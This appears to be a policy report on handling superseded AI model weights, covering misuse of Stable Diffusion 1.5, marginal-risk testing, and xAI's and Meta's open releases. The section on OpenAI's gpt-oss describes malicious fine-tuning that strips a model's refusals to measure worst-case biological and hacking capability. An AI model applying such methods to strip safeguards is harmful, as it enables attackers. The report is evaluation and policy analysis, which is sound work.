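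The lack of data on biology is itself a serious problem. On these figures, the leaked model would lead to one extra successful biological attack every 20,000 years at launch and one every 3,100 years four years later. Both rates are too low for anyone to detect the change in incident records. The model would also lead to five extra successful cyberattacks in the first year and two in the year four years later, which an investigator might be able to count. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety, a warning that applies most strongly to rare and very destructive attacks.

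### Abuse imagery and Stable Diffusion 1.5

The use of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make sexual abuse imagery provides much better evidence of what people do with an old model. Runway publicly released the weights of this image generator in October 2022, and they have been available in the same form for four years, although the model is not a language model and was not stolen.

Earlier models in the same series were difficult to use for targeted abuse. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people at first used them mainly to make sexual images of celebrities. Within months, volunteers had built software for adapting the models to depict particular people, and simple interfaces for users without technical skills. Almost anyone with photographs online could then become a target. N and u had both risen sharply, although the original weights had not changed.

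The developers could change later models but not the copies that people already had. Stable Diffusion 2.0 appeared in the autumn of 2022, after its developer removed pornographic material from the training data. TechInformed reports that researchers at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, then saw offenders complaining that the newer version was harder to misuse. Version 1.5 came from a less carefully filtered dataset. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* identified hundreds of known abuse images in the dataset behind the Stable Diffusion series. Offenders therefore had good reason to keep the old model.

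Two years later, version 1.5 was still the most popular base model among offenders dedicated to the sexual abuse of children, according to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) by Thorn, an American child-safety charity. Most of these offenders used versions that other people had trained further. In samples Thorn examined from such communities, the share of AI-generated abuse images that looked photorealistic rose from about 66% in June 2023 to 82.8% in a later sample. Photorealistic AI images remained at around 1% of all abuse files in those communities. Other models may account for some of the improvement, but the figures are consistent with users continuing to get better results from an old base model.

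The amount of AI-generated material was large even though it was a small share of the total. The IWF's *Online child sex abuse material, boosted by AI* (2024) reports that users of a single forum shared 3,512 AI-generated images and videos in 30 days.

Attempts to withdraw the model had little effect. In late summer 2024, version 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, after campaigners had contacted several of the organisations behind it. Thorn thought Runway had probably taken it down. Other sites still carried it, and a copy had evidently returned to Hugging Face by the time Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found more than 3 million downloads of version 1.5 a month there. Flux, a newer and better open model from Black Forest Labs, had 1.1 million. Most people who download version 1.5 presumably have legitimate uses for it,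 so the figure is a better measure of how available the model is than of how often people abuse it.

Offenders kept using the old model for several reasons. Someone who already gets photorealistic images gains little from a better generator, which fits Pilz and colleagues' idea of a performance ceiling. Many add-ons also work only with the base model they were trained on. Privacy mattered too. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that offenders advise one another against AI services that run on a company's servers, because the company might trace them, and that some forums ban people who try to use such services. These users therefore choose among models they can run privately, so the old model should be compared with those rather than with the best model on the market.

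Newer open models have nonetheless taken over part of the misuse. Hawkins and colleagues examined about 11,000 variants of Stable Diffusion and 4,400 of Flux, and found that 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants were made to depict real, identifiable people. On one hosting site, the Flux versions had almost as many downloads as the Stable Diffusion versions, although Flux was only a few months old. Version 1.5 was not built to produce video, where Kamachee and colleagues found that a few newer open-weight models dominate. The IWF counted 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Thorn's evidence that version 1.5 was offenders' first choice dates from November 2024, and the model's share has probably shrunk since.

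An old model can cause more harm even as its share of misuse falls. In a hypothetical case where total misuse grows fivefold while version 1.5's share falls from 60% to 20%, misuse of version 1.5 rises by two-thirds. If version 1.5 vanished, some of that misuse might move to newer models, so the raw count may overstate its uplift.

Defences have done less against image abuse than they can in cybersecurity. No software patch can protect the person in a photograph, and software that detects copies of known abuse images does not recognise newly generated ones. Giving responsible users a stronger image model does not stop others from using a weaker one for abuse.

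In this case, the adaptation buffer was also too short for British law to adapt. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, the first generator to produce roughly photorealistic images on demand, in April 2022 and kept its weights private. The first Stable Diffusion model with public weights followed in August, so the buffer lasted four months. The British government did not announce a criminal offence covering AI tools made to generate child abuse images until February 2025, and the bill containing it was still before Parliament when the IWF published its 2026 report.

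## Measuring an old model against what is already public

An old model gives attackers no uplift once a free model provides the same help, so a developer needs to compare the two before relaxing the old model's protection. The comparison is with the public baseline, which is the most capable open-weight models available at the time for the kind of harm in question. The risk that the old model would add to this baseline is its marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors set out the concept in 2024, and Zhang calls it central to many analyses of AI risk.

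### The marginal-risk test

The tester first chooses a domain, such as biological weapons or network intrusion, and the attackers to consider. An average over many skills could hide the one that matters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends paying particular attention to bottleneck capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether an attack can succeed.

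The next step is to set a public baseline for each domain, since the strongest open model for hacking may not be the strongest for biology. Each baseline should list only models that these attackers could run. Closed models that anyone can buy access to are a separate case because, although attackers may manage to misuse them, the provider can still close accounts and tighten safeguards.

The tester then has to draw out the full capability of both the old model and the baseline models by removing their refusals, connecting them to suitable tools and perhaps training them further in the domain. Doing this only for the old model would overstate its marginal risk, while doing it only for the baseline models would understate it. Understating the risk is the worse error for a developer considering publication, because it cannot take the weights back once they are public. A tester with a limited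 budget should therefore spend most of it on the old model.

It is hard to judge whether a difference in scores matters. A three-point lead on a biology exam does not mean that an attack is three percentage points more likely to succeed. The stakes also differ between domains, so a gap that a tester could ignore in cyber might be decisive in biology. With the invented launch figures used earlier, an uplift of 0.1 percentage points causes $5 million of expected harm a year in biology and only $50,000 in cyber.

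An old model can also score lower than the baseline overall and still add to what an attacker can do. An attacker who has both models can use each for the steps it does best, so the tester should compare them step by step where possible.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The fullest published example of such a test concerns gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI trained it specifically for open release, and it was not a retired flagship. The case therefore shows how a company can test weights before publishing them, but it is not evidence of a company discarding old ones.

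Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined a skilled team of attackers that could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that team, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles from competitions. They call this procedure malicious fine-tuning.

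The first comparison was with o3, a leading closed model, to check absolute risk. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second comparison was with the public baseline at the time, represented by DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
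|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Not given | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 |
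| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Not measured | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Not measured | Both 0% | Not compared |

The fine-tuned model beat the expert score only on the long-form questions. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" but would not significantly advance the frontier. Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers a slightly different version of the model, ranks o3 first on tacit knowledge too.

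The comparison with open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other models. In a fairer comparison, they tested the released version of gpt-oss without a browser, and another open model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

The baseline also changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. SecureBio, the non-profit that ran the outside biology tests, compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek-R1, the strongest open model at the time, and found the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had released the same weights a couple of months earlier, they would probably have had a clearer lead over other public models.

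Malicious fine-tuning helped very little in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. More attempts would help. The testers counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 tries, and they estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker privately searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would risk detection.

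METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, while METR's table lists eight as adopted.

METR considers five of the six urgent recommendations implemented. It considers the sixth, publishing clear criteria for when a model counts as "High", only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore examine how OpenAI measured gpt-oss, but not how close the model came to those thresholds. METR also notes that the study left out actors with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker, such as a biotechnology start-up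 that might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and then publish the result.

The same method would work on a superseded model. OpenAI first tried it on o4-mini, a closed model whose weights it was not planning to publish. If such a test cost as much as the hypothetical attacker's budget, it would cost less than $10 million. Strict protection costs an extra $30 million a year in the earlier invented example, so a test that justified relaxing it would pay for itself within months.

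### The public baseline in late 2026

Open models have improved a great deal since gpt-oss. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and it then published the model's weights. Several groups have estimated how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, which means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Hugging Face's autumn report gives a range of two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article.

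*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, which puts Kimi K3 95 days behind at its release. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases by a day every day until a better open model appears.

These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, intentionally or not, so the private tests may be the better guide.

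The estimates also start from an open model and look back to the first closed model that was as good. A developer with an old closed model instead needs to know how long an open model takes to match that particular one. This can take longer than the average lag if the closed model was a big advance when it came out. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's index as of May 2026. An open model not ranked in Epoch's data may have matched some of the closed models sooner.

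| Closed model | Release | Score | Open model at least as good | Release | Score | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | November 2024 | 129 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | May 2025 | 142 | 6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143 | Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | July 2025 | 146 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 152 | 8 |
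| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 150 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 152 | 5 |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so the true dates could be some months earlier or later. But even with a lag of ten months, open models would have caught up with a two-year-old model 14 months ago, and with a lag of four months, 20 months ago. The GPT-4o version in the table is now two years old, and Kimi K2.6 was already 22 points ahead of it in April, nearly three times the average gap between the best open and closed models. The weights of a typical flagship from 2024 would give an attacker no more general capability than free models already do.

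A model that its developer has only just replaced may or may not already have a publicly available equal. Kimi K3.1 Pro equals Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has already replaced with Fable 5.2, but GPT-5 had been superseded for about five months when Kimi K2.6 appeared.

Some attackers cannot run the best open model. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and require 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The larger version of gpt-oss fits on one such chip. For a hobbyist, the baseline is the best open model that runs on a home computer, and an old flagship small enough to run there might still be an improvement. That advantage probably doesn't last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year or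 less.

### When every release adds only a little

A series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each one passes the marginal-risk test. Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that adds no more than 10% to the hazard from models already public. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so after 20 releases the hazard could be 6.7 times what it was at the start (1.1²⁰). Ten developers could reach that level in a year by each publishing two models that comply with the rule.

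Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could push public models up to "High" capability or beyond without any single large step. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also warn that small increases can compound. They advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release.

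Wallace and colleagues reply that developers should weigh absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A developer would then hold back a model that crossed a fixed danger threshold, however little it added to what was already public. It would also help to compare each release with the models that were public on a fixed date. If the rule in the example allowed a total increase of 50% over the open models of 1 January, it would permit four releases and block the fifth. But a company that kept to such a limit could not make its competitors do the same, so the limit would need the backing of a government or an industry-wide agreement.

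The objection is much weaker against publishing a model that is already behind the baseline. If free models are at least as useful at every step of an attack, releasing any number of such older models doesn't raise the baseline, and the next developer faces the same test as before. Risk accumulates when developers release models that are still slightly ahead of everything public, and a recently superseded flagship can easily be one of them.

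A fixed threshold becomes harder to apply once public models have crossed it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.AI, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An old closed model with the same ability is dangerous by any absolute standard, but securing its weights would do almost nothing to protect Firefox users. Strict protection is worthwhile when the old model can do something that public models can't.

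The baseline should include only weights that people can already download, not models that developers expect rivals to publish soon. If a company publishes a dangerous capability four months before anyone else would have, defenders lose four months of preparation.

### Domains that do not follow the average

A general index can be badly wrong about a particular kind of harm. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, then the best open model for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short, self-contained tasks. On a simulated attack that required sustained planning, GLM-5.2 only matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Both lags are shorter than in most of 2025, when AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

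Researchers disagree on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in overall capability. Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026, compared with its estimate of four months for overall capability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the opposite when it assessed GLM-5.2. It judged the model similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in cyber capability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The two groups used different tests, and a developer's decision about the same weights could depend on which group it trusted.

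A small lag in general capability can hide much larger lags in specific skills, as it does with Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but far behind the leading American models at 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading closed models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

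A model can be only three months behind on a general index and still be unable to do the most dangerous thing the leading models can do. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber capability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both of which now have successors. Judging from Kimi K3, anyone who stole either model's weights would have gained a hacking tool well beyond anything public that summer. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap since, but a developer would have to test it on these tasks before relying on that.

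Tse and colleagues propose matching the amount of testing to a model's position relative to the closed frontier, with only light checks for a release well below it. The weakness of this proposal is that every old flagship eventually falls well below the closed frontier, and when the leaders advance quickly, this can happen while it is still ahead of every open model in some dangerous skill. A superseded model's distance from the public baseline in each domain is a better guide to how much testing it needs.

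### Old results and unmeasured baselines

Test results go out of date even though the weights do not change. OpenAI no longer reports results on high-school hacking puzzles because they are now too easy for models' scores to be useful in judging risk. An old model's launch scores may come from tests like these, which cannot distinguish it from a modern open model. To compare the two, the developer has to run both on the same current tests.

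Scores can also miss practical differences. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier at its release, not very different from Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a model that matches another on benchmarks may still be much less useful to an attacker who needs it to work reliably for hours.

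Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model after a material change in its training, architecture, tools or mode of release. A model in storage rarely changes in any of these ways, so a developer that relied on this list might never retest an old one. It would be better to retest when a new leading open model is released or a new elicitation technique appears.

Developers cannot take back open weights once they are released, so the public baseline rises and almost never falls. A finding that open models already match an old model is therefore fairly durable, although a new technique that worked unusually well on the old model could overturn it. If the old model is still ahead, that result will probably be out of date within months, and a developer that never repeats the test may keep paying for protection it no longer needs.

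The hardest part in practice is finding a baseline. Tse and colleagues say that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives, and Zhang notes that shared baselines are often difficult to establish. One reason is the resources that testing the alternatives requires. Wallace and colleagues did not have the capacity to fine-tune every rival model, and AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

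A public body could save developers from each repeating this work by testing every leading open model once, with full elicitation in each domain. Any company could then compare its old weights with the results. AISI and CAISI already do part of this for hacking. The need is greater in biology, because AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. The gpt-oss study measured a baseline in biology, but it is more than a year old and used Kimi K2. A developer that wants to know today whether an old model would add to the biological hazard would have to measure Kimi K3.1 Pro and its rivals itself.

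## Releasing superseded weights openly

xAI has published the weights of two flagship Grok models and promised a third. Meta published a model in October 2026 that it had almost certainly superseded six weeks earlier. Meta reported safety tests with its release, but xAI does not seem to have done so with either of its own.

### The Grok releases

xAI launched Grok in November 2023 and published the weights of the model behind it, Grok-1, on 17 March 2024. Grok-1 was then four months old and still the company's newest model, but xAI announced its successor, Grok-1.5, eleven days later. The software developer Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, noted that xAI used the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. The file took up 318 gigabytes, and Willison thought that running it would probably take 320 gigabytes of graphics memory.

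xAI's own tests had put Grok-1 ahead of GPT-3.5 but behind GPT-4, which was itself a year old when the weights came out. xAI released the raw model, before any training to act as an assistant, so it had no refusals for anybody to remove. There seems to be no published safety assessment. The omission probably did little harm, since a model weaker than GPT-4 had little to offer an attacker.

The next release came in August 2025. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, called the model Grok 2.5 and "our best model last year", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. The download page, *Grok 2*, describes a model xAI trained and used in 2024. Grok-2 had launched in August 2024, so the weights were between eight and twelve months old, and xAI had since released both Grok 3 and Grok 4. Free alternatives had also overtaken it. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges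 Grok 3 Release in Six Months* listed the Chinese models Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as the leading open models that month.

Grok 2.5 therefore probably added nothing to the public baseline in general ability. Whether it added anything in biology or hacking is unknown, because the download page has instructions for running the model but no safety evaluation. xAI does publicise safety tests of its current models. In September 2026 it announced that the company LatchBio had found Grok 4.6 better than any other frontier system at detecting and refusing dangerous biological queries. A test of refusals would have been little use for Grok 2.5 once its weights were public.

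When Musk announced the Grok 2.5 release, he wrote that xAI would open Grok 3 "in about 6 months", or around February 2026. That month, Musk answered "Yes" when someone on X asked whether Grok 3 would become openly available, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026).

xAI does not appear to have kept the promise by December 2026. SpaceXSI (2026), as the company now calls itself, lists no open release of Grok 3 among its announcements up to mid-October. Its page on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is headed SpaceXAI, offered no language model except Grok-1 in September. Neither list is conclusive, because both also leave out Grok 2.5. But the release of such a well-known model would have been hard to miss, and 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* describes Reddit users complaining in mid-2026 that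 it had not happened.

Grok 3 is now more than 21 months old. OpenAI's o3 came out two months after Grok 3 and was probably stronger, and by January 2026 an open-weight model had matched o3 on Epoch AI's index. So open models had probably caught up with Grok 3 in general ability before the promised date.

### Meta's return to open weights

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years but kept the weights of Muse Spark private when it launched the model in April 2026. Chan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that in August Meta openly released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised developers access to the stronger Muse Spark 1.2. Meta is almost certainly the "major US lab" that Mozilla said in September had returned to open weights.

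On 2 September Meta shipped Muse Spark 1.3. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had not decided whether to publish the new model's weights but still planned to publish those of version 1.2. Meta released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026), gives no version number, but the file name of the cover image includes "1-2". The model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

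Meta gave the model extra safety training before publishing it, so the public weights probably differ from the ones behind the commercial product. That training won't stop anyone willing to fine-tune the model. Meta also tested the model under its own safety framework and reported that it met the thresholds for release. It published detailed results in a model card on the day of release, but the full evaluation report will come later, too late for any problem found in it to influence the decision.

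Meta now does roughly what xAI did with Grok 2.5, selling its newest model and publishing an older one. It has kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that, according to Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology. Meta waited six weeks to publish its older model, much less time than xAI, which published Grok 2.5 six months after Grok 3 had superseded it.

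| Model | Weights published | Age at publication | Standing at the time | Licence | Published safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | March 2024 | 4 months | Behind GPT-4 | Apache 2.0 | None found |
| Grok 2.5 | August 2025 | 8 to 12 months | Behind the leading Chinese open models | xAI's own, with a ban on training rival models | None found |
| Grok 3 | Apparently not yet | 21 months so far | Probably overtaken by open models | None yet | None found |
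| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Under 6 months | The best American open model, by Meta's account | Meta's own, with limited commercial terms | Model card, with a full report to follow |

Meta claims only to have the best *American* open model, which suggests that a Chinese open model was better overall. If so, the release probably did little to improve the general ability of the best openly available models, though it could still have improved what they can do in a particular domain.

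### What a company gains, and why it waits

Goodwill is the most obvious gain. In July 2026 users discovered that xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, could upload the entire contents of a folder to the company's servers, including one user's passwords and private documents. Willison (2026) reports in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that xAI published the tool's whole codebase a day later. The timing suggests that the company hoped to win back trust. Releasing Grok-1 also let xAI present itself as more open than OpenAI, which Musk had sued less than three weeks earlier for allegedly abandoning its founding mission.

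Developers who adopt a free model also help its publisher by adapting it to different chips, writing tools for it and finding its faults, and some later pay for the newer model. Wang expects Chinese developers to build on Muse Spark Open and welcomes this, because Meta wants open AI development to centre on the United States. A company may also recruit researchers more easily if outsiders can see and use their work, although it is hard to say how many people take a job for that reason.

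A free model also limits how much rivals can charge for theirs. This tactic suits a company that is behind, because it gives up few sales of its own while the leaders may lose many. Chan observes that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which has taken the same approach to openness. OpenAI did publish gpt-oss, but it built that model for release and kept its flagships private.

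Most of these gains shrink as the model ages, because developers have less use for a model that free alternatives have overtaken. Grok-1 has about 52,000 stars on GitHub, which are roughly like bookmarks. On Hugging Face, the Grok 2.5 weights had 7,813 downloads in a month and only seven fine-tuned versions, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million monthly downloads in its third year. The comparison is rough, since Grok 2.5 needs eight data-centre chips and Stable Diffusion, an image model, needs one home graphics card. Still, a company that wants attention and developers has a reason to publish weights soon after they are superseded, when they are most likely to be ahead of the public baseline.

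However, developers have commercial reasons to withhold an old model's weights. The model may still be selling, and its weights may reveal the design of the current flagship. The second reason could explain the delay in releasing Grok 3. Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both based on a model with three trillion parameters. Grok 4.1 was still xAI's newest flagship in February 2026, so publishing Grok 3 on schedule might have revealed a lot to rivals about a product that xAI was still selling. xAI's flagship is now Grok 4.7, but the objection still applies if that model uses a similar design.

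Publishing weights can also create legal risk, because copyright holders can search a public model for passages of their work. xAI seems to have considered this, since its Grok 2 licence ends the right to use the model for anyone who sues claiming that it infringes a patent or copyright. The similar clause in the Apache licence covers only patents.

### The Grok 2.5 licence as evidence of value

The licence change between Grok-1 and Grok 2.5 gives some indication of how much xAI valued the newer weights. Grok-1's Apache 2.0 licence allows competitors to build rival products with it. The Grok 2 licence, which xAI (2025) revised that November, allows research and non-commercial use, and commercial use by anyone who follows the company's usage policy. But it forbids using the model, its derivatives or its outputs to train or improve any other general-purpose AI model. The original terms also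 included this ban, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. The AI engineer Tim Kellogg called some of the terms "anti-competitive".

Taken at face value, the ban means that xAI had given up on most sales of Grok 2.5 but still saw value in it as training material. However, such a clause is easy to include, and xAI's lawyers may have added it out of habit. A rival that wanted to distil an open model in August 2025 had at least four better ones to choose from. The licence is also carelessly drafted, since one clause forbids training other models on the outputs while another states that the agreement places no restrictions on how people use them. The licence is therefore decent evidence that xAI wanted to keep competitors from benefiting, but weak evidence that the weights were worth much to those competitors.

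A restrictive licence protects a developer's commercial interests better than it prevents misuse, because a large competitor has assets to lose in a lawsuit and will probably obey the terms, while a criminal will ignore them. xAI can revoke the licence and demand that users delete their copies, but it cannot check whether they do.

Suppose a developer expects to lose $50 million by publishing an old model under a permissive licence, mostly because rivals would train on it. If a restrictive licence prevents $30 million of that loss, the developer loses only $20 million. The expected harm from misuse is the same under either licence. A restrictive licence can therefore lead a developer to publish earlier, when the weights are more likely to be hazardous.

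The commercial terms of Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open let many developers use the model for free, which implies that others have to pay or negotiate. Meta can therefore still earn money from weights it has already released.

### Delayed release in software

Software companies published old products long before xAI did. The games company id Software released the source code of Doom in 1997 and Quake in 1999, three to four years after each game went on sale. By then the company was selling games built on newer technology, and hobbyists have kept the old ones running ever since.

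Some companies now write the delay into a licence. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB developed, the vendor publishes its code immediately but reserves some or all commercial use for itself. Each version becomes open source on a date the vendor sets, at most four years after its release. HashiCorp, which makes cloud management tools, adopted the licence in 2023 with the full four-year delay. The software company Sentry introduced a similar licence that year with a two-year delay. The vendor gets a head start over competitors, and customers know they will be able to maintain the software themselves if the vendor abandons it.

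An AI company could promise to publish each flagship on a similar schedule, but that promise would be much easier to break than the Business Source License. Under that license, customers already have the code, and their new rights take effect on the set date without any action by the vendor. A model's weights stay secret until the developer uploads them. Musk's six-month date for Grok 3 passed without a release, and nobody outside the company could force one.

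When code under the Business Source License becomes open source, people gain permission to use something they could already read, so someone willing to break the law gains nothing new. Publishing secret weights gives that person access to the model itself.

Releasing old source code can harm other people, but usually in limited ways. After id Software released Quake's code, players altered it to cheat in online matches. More seriously, attackers might study published code to find flaws in systems that still run it, but the owners can patch or replace the software. The code does not become more powerful as hardware gets cheaper, and an old game engine can't help anyone make a pathogen. An old AI model, however, can become more useful to attackers as elicitation methods improve, and the victims may have no connection with the model.

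A fixed delay also applies regardless of how capable the model is. If developers had released every flagship model's weights six months after launch, o3's would have become public in October 2025 and GPT-5's in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's figures, that would have been three months before an open model matched o3 and two months before one matched GPT-5. Claude Opus 4's weights would have stayed closed for four months after an open model caught up with it.

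Lengthening the delay prevents some early releases but holds back more harmless models. With a four-year wait, as in the Business Source License, the original GPT-4 would stay private until March 2027, although free models overtook it long ago. A 12-month wait would make Anthropic's Mythos Preview public in April 2027, and nobody can know today whether open models will match its hacking ability by then. A developer that wants to commit in advance could instead promise to publish once open models match its old model in every dangerous domain. This would make the release date less certain but tie it to what determines the hazard.

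### The case for publishing retired models

The best argument for publishing retired models is their value to research. When a company withdraws a model that scientists have used, nobody outside the company can repeat their experiments exactly. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that about a hundred academic papers had used. It restored access for researchers only after they protested. A published model stays available even if its developer stops offering it, and researchers can examine its internal workings, which they cannot do through an ordinary API.

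Published weights would especially help safety research. If several retired flagship models were public, researchers could apply each year's new elicitation techniques to the same weights and measure how much additional capability the techniques reveal. They could also check whether the developers' launch tests missed anything.

How much researchers learn depends on what else the company publishes. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry records that xAI released the model's final weights but no training code, no information about the data and no weights from before its assistant training. Willison found almost no information about Grok-1's training data either. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the training data information required by the standard definition of open source AI. Researchers can study how such a model behaves, but they will have trouble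 working out why it came to behave that way.

People attached to a retired model, like those who campaigned to save GPT-4o, could keep using it if the developer published the weights. Few individuals own the necessary hardware, so most would need someone else to run it for them. None of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face offers Grok 2.5, although 92 people have asked for it. But GPT-4o has a much more devoted following, so a company would probably find it worth hosting.

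The most ambitious argument concerns power. In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg warned that people will be worse off if a few companies, governments or other institutions control the most advanced AI, and argued that developers should distribute it broadly. He also called for lower American barriers to open models so that they can compete with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). This argument supports open models in general but applies poorly to retired flagships. Publishing a model that free alternatives have already overtaken is usually safe, but it gives people no new power. Only a model close to the frontier would shift the balance of power, and those models also carry the greatest danger of misuse. Meta has not resolved this conflict either, since it sells Muse Wonder without releasing the weights.

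Researchers and loyal users mostly need to run a retired model, and a developer can often allow that without releasing the weights. Zuckerberg's goal is harder to meet this way, because a company that keeps the only copy can withdraw access whenever it likes.

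## Keeping or deleting weights after retirement

Developers keep most of their retired models without publishing them. Storing them costs little. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, cites rough estimates from three AI models that one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights would cost less than $100 a year to store. Protecting that copy from theft costs far more, and a company could let this protection lapse without deciding to.

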